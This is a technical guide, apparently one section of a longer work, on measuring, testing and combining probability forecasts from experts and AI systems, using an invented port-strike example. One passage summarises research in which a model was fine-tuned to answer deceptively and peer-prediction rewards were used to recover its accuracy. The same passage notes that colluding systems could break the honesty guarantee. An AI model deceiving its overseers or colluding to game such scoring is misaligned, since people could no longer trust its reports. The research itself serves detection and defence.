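The right number of repetitions depends on the system. When Sun and colleagues repeatedly asked models how risky the same situation was, the average spread was 0.2% of the mean answer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20% for Qwen3-Max. If the mean answer is 0.70, a system with a 20% spread would need about 50 repetitions to reach a standard error of 0.02. A short pilot can show how many repetitions a system needs. More repetitions reduce only random error, so they don't help when a system gives the same wrong answer every time.

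The agency describes the $7 million and $10 million costs in separate contexts and asks for a decision in each. Yamin and colleagues split this request into two questions, first asking the model whether it could decide and then what it would choose if it had to. The second question produces a usable choice even from a system that tends to defer.

The agency lets each of the three systems search for its own evidence. Giving them all the same file would make differences between them easier to interpret, but any mistake in the file would affect all three. The agency hides any market price from the systems and logs the pages each one reads to see how much their sources overlap.

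### 5. Add questions with answers

The agency asks each expert to forecast a few events with known chances, such as dice rolls, under that expert's own payment scheme. The answers show whether the payment distorts the expert's reports, but they don't test the expert's knowledge of ports.

AI systems may have been trained on the answers to resolved questions, so the agency asks unresolved questions and waits for the outcomes, which Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard. It writes questions about strikes, wage deals and shipping delays that will resolve within six weeks, while it can still move the shipments.

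Forty such questions can reveal only large errors. If a system gives about 0.70 to forty independent events, the share that happen has a standard error of 0.07. Distinguishing a frequency of 0.64 from one of 0.70 takes about 230 events with forecasts near 0.70. An AI system can answer enough questions to produce that many, but ten busy experts can't.

### 6. Run the checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
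|---|---|---|
| Many experts report exactly 0.5 | Hedging, probability weighting, loss aversion or no opinion | Offer single choices between a bet on the event and a known chance |
| An expert's answers for closure and no closure add up to less than 1 | Dislike of unknown odds | Average the first answer with 1 minus the second |
| Reports of known chances are too close to 0.5 | The payment distorts reports | Use these answers to correct the forecast |
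| An AI system's probability moves when the prompt names a reward | Sensitivity to wording | Use the plain prompt, and drop the system if other harmless changes also move it |
| An AI system's decisions add information about outcomes beyond its probabilities | Noise, or information missing from the stated number | Average more answers, then retest |
| An AI system does much better on resolved questions than on new ones | It recalls the outcomes | Judge it on the new questions only |
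| Two AI systems depart from the experts in the same direction on question after question | Shared information or shared errors | Average the two and count them once |

With a spread of 0.1 and 25 answers per prompt, a shift of more than about 0.06 between two prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. The last check compares the systems with the experts because misses alone are weak evidence, since even perfect forecasters would all be surprised by the same unlikely events.

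In the invented panel, the eight experts who answered the lists and have no stake give an average probability of 0.67 for a closure and 0.28 for no closure. These sum to 0.95, which suggests a mild dislike of unknown odds. Averaging 0.67 with 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 gives a corrected probability of 0.695. The AI systems average 0.76, 0.75 and 0.70, and the first two consistently differ from the experts in the same direction.

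### 7. Test the decision instead of the forecast

The expert with the old contract reports 0.64. If this expert is cautious about money, the belief is higher, and the agency needs to know whether it is above 0.70. With exponential utility, the inversion formula gives logit(p) = logit(0.64) + 0.28θ. Setting p to 0.70 gives

θ = (0.847 − 0.575) / 0.28 = 0.97.

The agency only needs to find out whether θ is above or below 0.97. An expert with θ = 0.97 values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so one choice between that gamble and a sure $38 is enough. The expert's belief is above 0.70 if they take the $38 and below 0.70 if they take the gamble.

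Liu and Saona explain that θ depends on the size of the payments, so the gamble has to cover the same range as the score. If the contract paid up to $500, the comparison would be between about $192 and a 50% chance of $500.

The same calculation for other reports shows how quickly the test becomes sensitive near the threshold:

| Report | θ at which the belief reaches 0.70 | Value of an even chance of $100 at that θ |
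|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.21 | $27 |
| 0.62 | 1.49 | $33 |
| 0.64 | 0.97 | $38 |
| 0.66 | 0.58 | $43 |
| 0.68 | 0.26 | $47 |

Exponential utility is only one possible decision model, so the agency should find the crossing point for every model it can't rule out. For a report of 0.64, each distortion on its own gives:

| Decision model | The belief is above 0.70 if |
|---|---|
| Maximises expected payment | Never, because the belief is 0.64 |
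| Exponential utility | θ is above 0.97 |
| Loss aversion around the certain payment of 75 | Shortfalls count more than 1.31 times as much as gains |
| Probability weighting, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a) | a is below 0.78 (earlier examples used 0.65) |
| Money has a different value if the port closes | A dollar is worth less than 0.76 times as much after a closure |

Small distortions can also combine. A θ of 0.5 alone implies a belief of 0.67, and a dollar worth 15% less after a closure alone implies 0.68, but together they imply 0.71. If every plausible model put the belief on the same side of 0.70, the agency could stop asking questions. Here the models put it on both sides, so the agency needs another answer from the expert.

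A better follow-up than the gamble is to ask the expert for a report on an event with a known 70% chance, under the same payments. If they report 0.62 for that event, having reported 0.64 for a closure, they treat a closure as having more than a 70% chance. This comparison allows for curved utility, loss aversion and probability weighting without a formula for any of them. If the expert also dislikes unknown odds, their belief is higher still. The test doesn't detect outside stakes, so it depends on the first step.

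### Why an AI system needs a different test

The calculation with θ assumes that the reporter values the score and has a stable attitude to risk. The contract gives the expert a reason to care about the money, but there is no comparable evidence that a model values points offered in a prompt.

The evidence on stability is mixed. Sun and colleagues' ranking of models by caution mostly held across tasks, but their ranking by how strongly the models responded to perceived risk did not. Mikaelson and colleagues found that eight of nine models changed their choices when the tokens at stake determined something else, such as computing resources or money for a person. Almost all the reliable changes were towards caution.

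Shifts of this kind can be large enough to reverse the test's result. Kimi K3's extra caution when choosing for a human corresponds to a θ of about 0.7. If it applied the same caution to a score, a report of 0.66 would imply a belief of 0.71, but if it answered as it did when choosing for itself, the belief would be 0.66. The agency cannot know which attitude applies to a forecast about a port.

The agency can use a range of prompts instead of a range of θ. It varies the wording, the stated stakes and the beneficiary, and checks whether the system's average probability stays on the same side of 0.70. It then checks that the system's decisions under the stated costs are consistent with a probability on that side.

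The agency can also recalibrate the system's probability using the questions that resolve soon. This works only if the system answers the port question the same way it answers the others, so the agency asks them all in the same format and mixes them together.

### 8. Combine the reports

Averaging helps most when forecasters make different errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations used accurate models that differed from each other. If three equally accurate systems have errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the error only as much as averaging 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.15 independent systems would.

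A less accurate system can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the first system has a typical error of 0.10. Adding an equally accurate system whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first system's lowers the typical error of their average forecast to 0.097. Adding one with a typical error of 0.14 whose errors are uncorrelated with the first system's lowers it to 0.086.

A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Choosing systems from different companies may help less than expected. In one set of benchmark results from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*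 (2025), two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, and sharing a developer raised this by only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed on errors more often.

The choice of method matters for the port. These averages leave out the haulage firm's expert:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Nine experts only, with the report of 0.64 unchanged | 0.689 |
| Nine experts and three AI systems, all counted separately | 0.701 |
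| The same, with the two similar AI systems counted once | 0.696 |
| The same, with 0.64 replaced by 0.70 | 0.701 |

The last row uses the lowest belief consistent with the follow-up question, which puts the average at 0.696, close to the threshold. Including the haulage firm's expert would have raised the average to 0.718. At 0.696, leaving the shipments costs $6.96 million on average and moving them costs $7 million, so the wrong choice costs only $40,000 if the forecasts are about right. The agency has more reason to worry about an error common to the whole panel. If the real probability is 0.80, leaving the shipments costs $1 million more than moving them.

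The average may also be too cautious, because each forecaster has only part of the information. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to land heads 80% of the time or tails 80% of the time. Two people each flip it privately, see heads, and give the next flip a 0.68 chance of heads. Someone who knew about both flips would say 0.76, but if both people had watched the same flip, 0.68 would be right.

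Extremizing, a common adjustment, raises the odds implied by the average forecast to a power α above 1. With α = 2, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.84. This moves the forecast away from 0.5, which makes sense only if someone without the panel's information would start near 0.5 or lower. Most strike threats don't close a port for a week, and the experts have some separate sources, so any adjustment should be upwards, and the agency moves the shipments.

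### When the outcome comes late or never

Suppose the agency also asks whether the port will still handle most medicine imports in 2040, and whether an earlier pay offer would have prevented the strike vote. The agency will learn the first outcome too late to base the experts' pay on it, and nobody will ever observe the second.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 mechanisms and finds the evidence for them sparse and weak, partly because respondents struggle to understand them. Lehmann advises using real outcomes wherever possible. A proper scoring rule stays proper even if there is only a small chance of checking the answer, because that chance multiplies every expected score by the same number. The agency could ask about ten facts that are expensive to verify, then pay for a full investigation of one drawn at random. Each question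 would have a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so the payment would have to be ten times as large to keep the incentive the same.

If no check is possible, the agency can score a forecast against other people's forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues replace the outcome in the quadratic score with a proxy t, such as an extremized average of the other reports:

1 − (r − t)².

A reporter does best by reporting the value they expect t to take. This equals their belief only if they consider the proxy unbiased, meaning correct on average. For example, an expert may believe 0.85 because of private information but expect the others to produce a proxy of 0.70. That expert does best by reporting 0.70, so the rule suppresses the private information that the agency wants.

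Proxy scores have done better at ranking forecasters. On data from a geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues used 30 questions to predict which of two forecasters would do better on 30 others. Scores based on outcomes were right 71% of the time, and proxy scores 65%. With four or fewer questions, proxy scores did slightly better because they depend less on luck. As for incentives, Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and co-authors in which people told to predict superforecasters' answers were more accurate than people without incentives. That experiment used a separate, trusted reference group, which a panel of ten doesn't have.

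Hege and Kutyniok (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*. They score each model against an extremized combination of the other models' forecasts. These scores predicted later performance almost as well as scores based on outcomes. Averaging the log-odds and then extremizing worked consistently as a way to combine forecasts, while simple means and medians could perform poorly.

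Shared errors can reverse such a ranking. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.30, four systems share a misconception and report 0.70, and a fifth reports 0.35. Using Hege and Kutyniok's type of average with α = 2, the proxy for the fifth system is 0.84, which gives it a score of 0.76. The proxy for each of the others is 0.72, so they score above 0.99. If the systems were scored on outcomes instead, the fifth would average 0.79 and the others 0.63.

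Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different comparison, peer prediction. A third model, the "expert", estimates the probability of another participant's answer before and after seeing the answer being scored. The reward is the increase in log probability. If an answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. They fine-tuned a model to give deceptive answers, then used these rewards to recover most of the lost accuracy, with an expert about one sixtieth the size of the fine-tuned model.

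The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that all participants start from the same probabilities or, if they don't, that the pool is large and varied. It covers a single participant who lies, but not several who collude. Even without colluding, systems that share a misconception could earn rewards for predicting each other's mistakes.

A market can also pay people without observing the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters report in turn. The market ends at random and scores all but the last few forecasters against the final forecast, which can stand in for the truth because the final forecaster has seen every earlier report. The proof assumes that forecasters are risk-neutral, start from the same beliefs, and have information that is independent given the true answer. Three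 AI systems that have read the same articles violate the independence assumption.

*Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) proposes a market in endorsements for questions that never resolve. Each participant answers yes or no and can then trade an asset whose value is the share of yes answers. Those who answered yes may buy it at a randomly drawn price, and those who answered no may sell it.

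Suppose the question is whether an earlier pay offer would have prevented the vote, and yes and no start out equally likely. If the true answer is yes, 45% of experts will have evidence for yes, and if it is no, 20% will. All of this is common knowledge. An expert with evidence for yes expects the asset to be worth 0.37, and one without it expects 0.30, so at a price of 0.34 the first group buys and the second sells. The asset turns out to be worth 0.45 if the true answer is yes, in which case the buyers profit, and 0.20 if it is no, in which case the sellers profit. The agency believes whichever side made money. A majority vote among the experts would return no in both cases.

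*Follow the money*, a set of slides by Baillon, Tereick and Wang on an early version of their work, reports preliminary results from a test with about 750 US students. When most people would give the same answer regardless of which answer was true, the market was right 77% of the time and the majority 53%. The market did worse than the majority when the majority was a good guide, at 90% against more than 99%.

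The theory assumes two possible answers, a shared starting point, honest endorsements by the other participants and a very large number of people with separate evidence. Running one AI system a thousand times doesn't meet the last condition, because every run draws on the same training. If the system's errors dominate the market, the share of yes answers measures what the system tends to answer, and participants profit by predicting that tendency.
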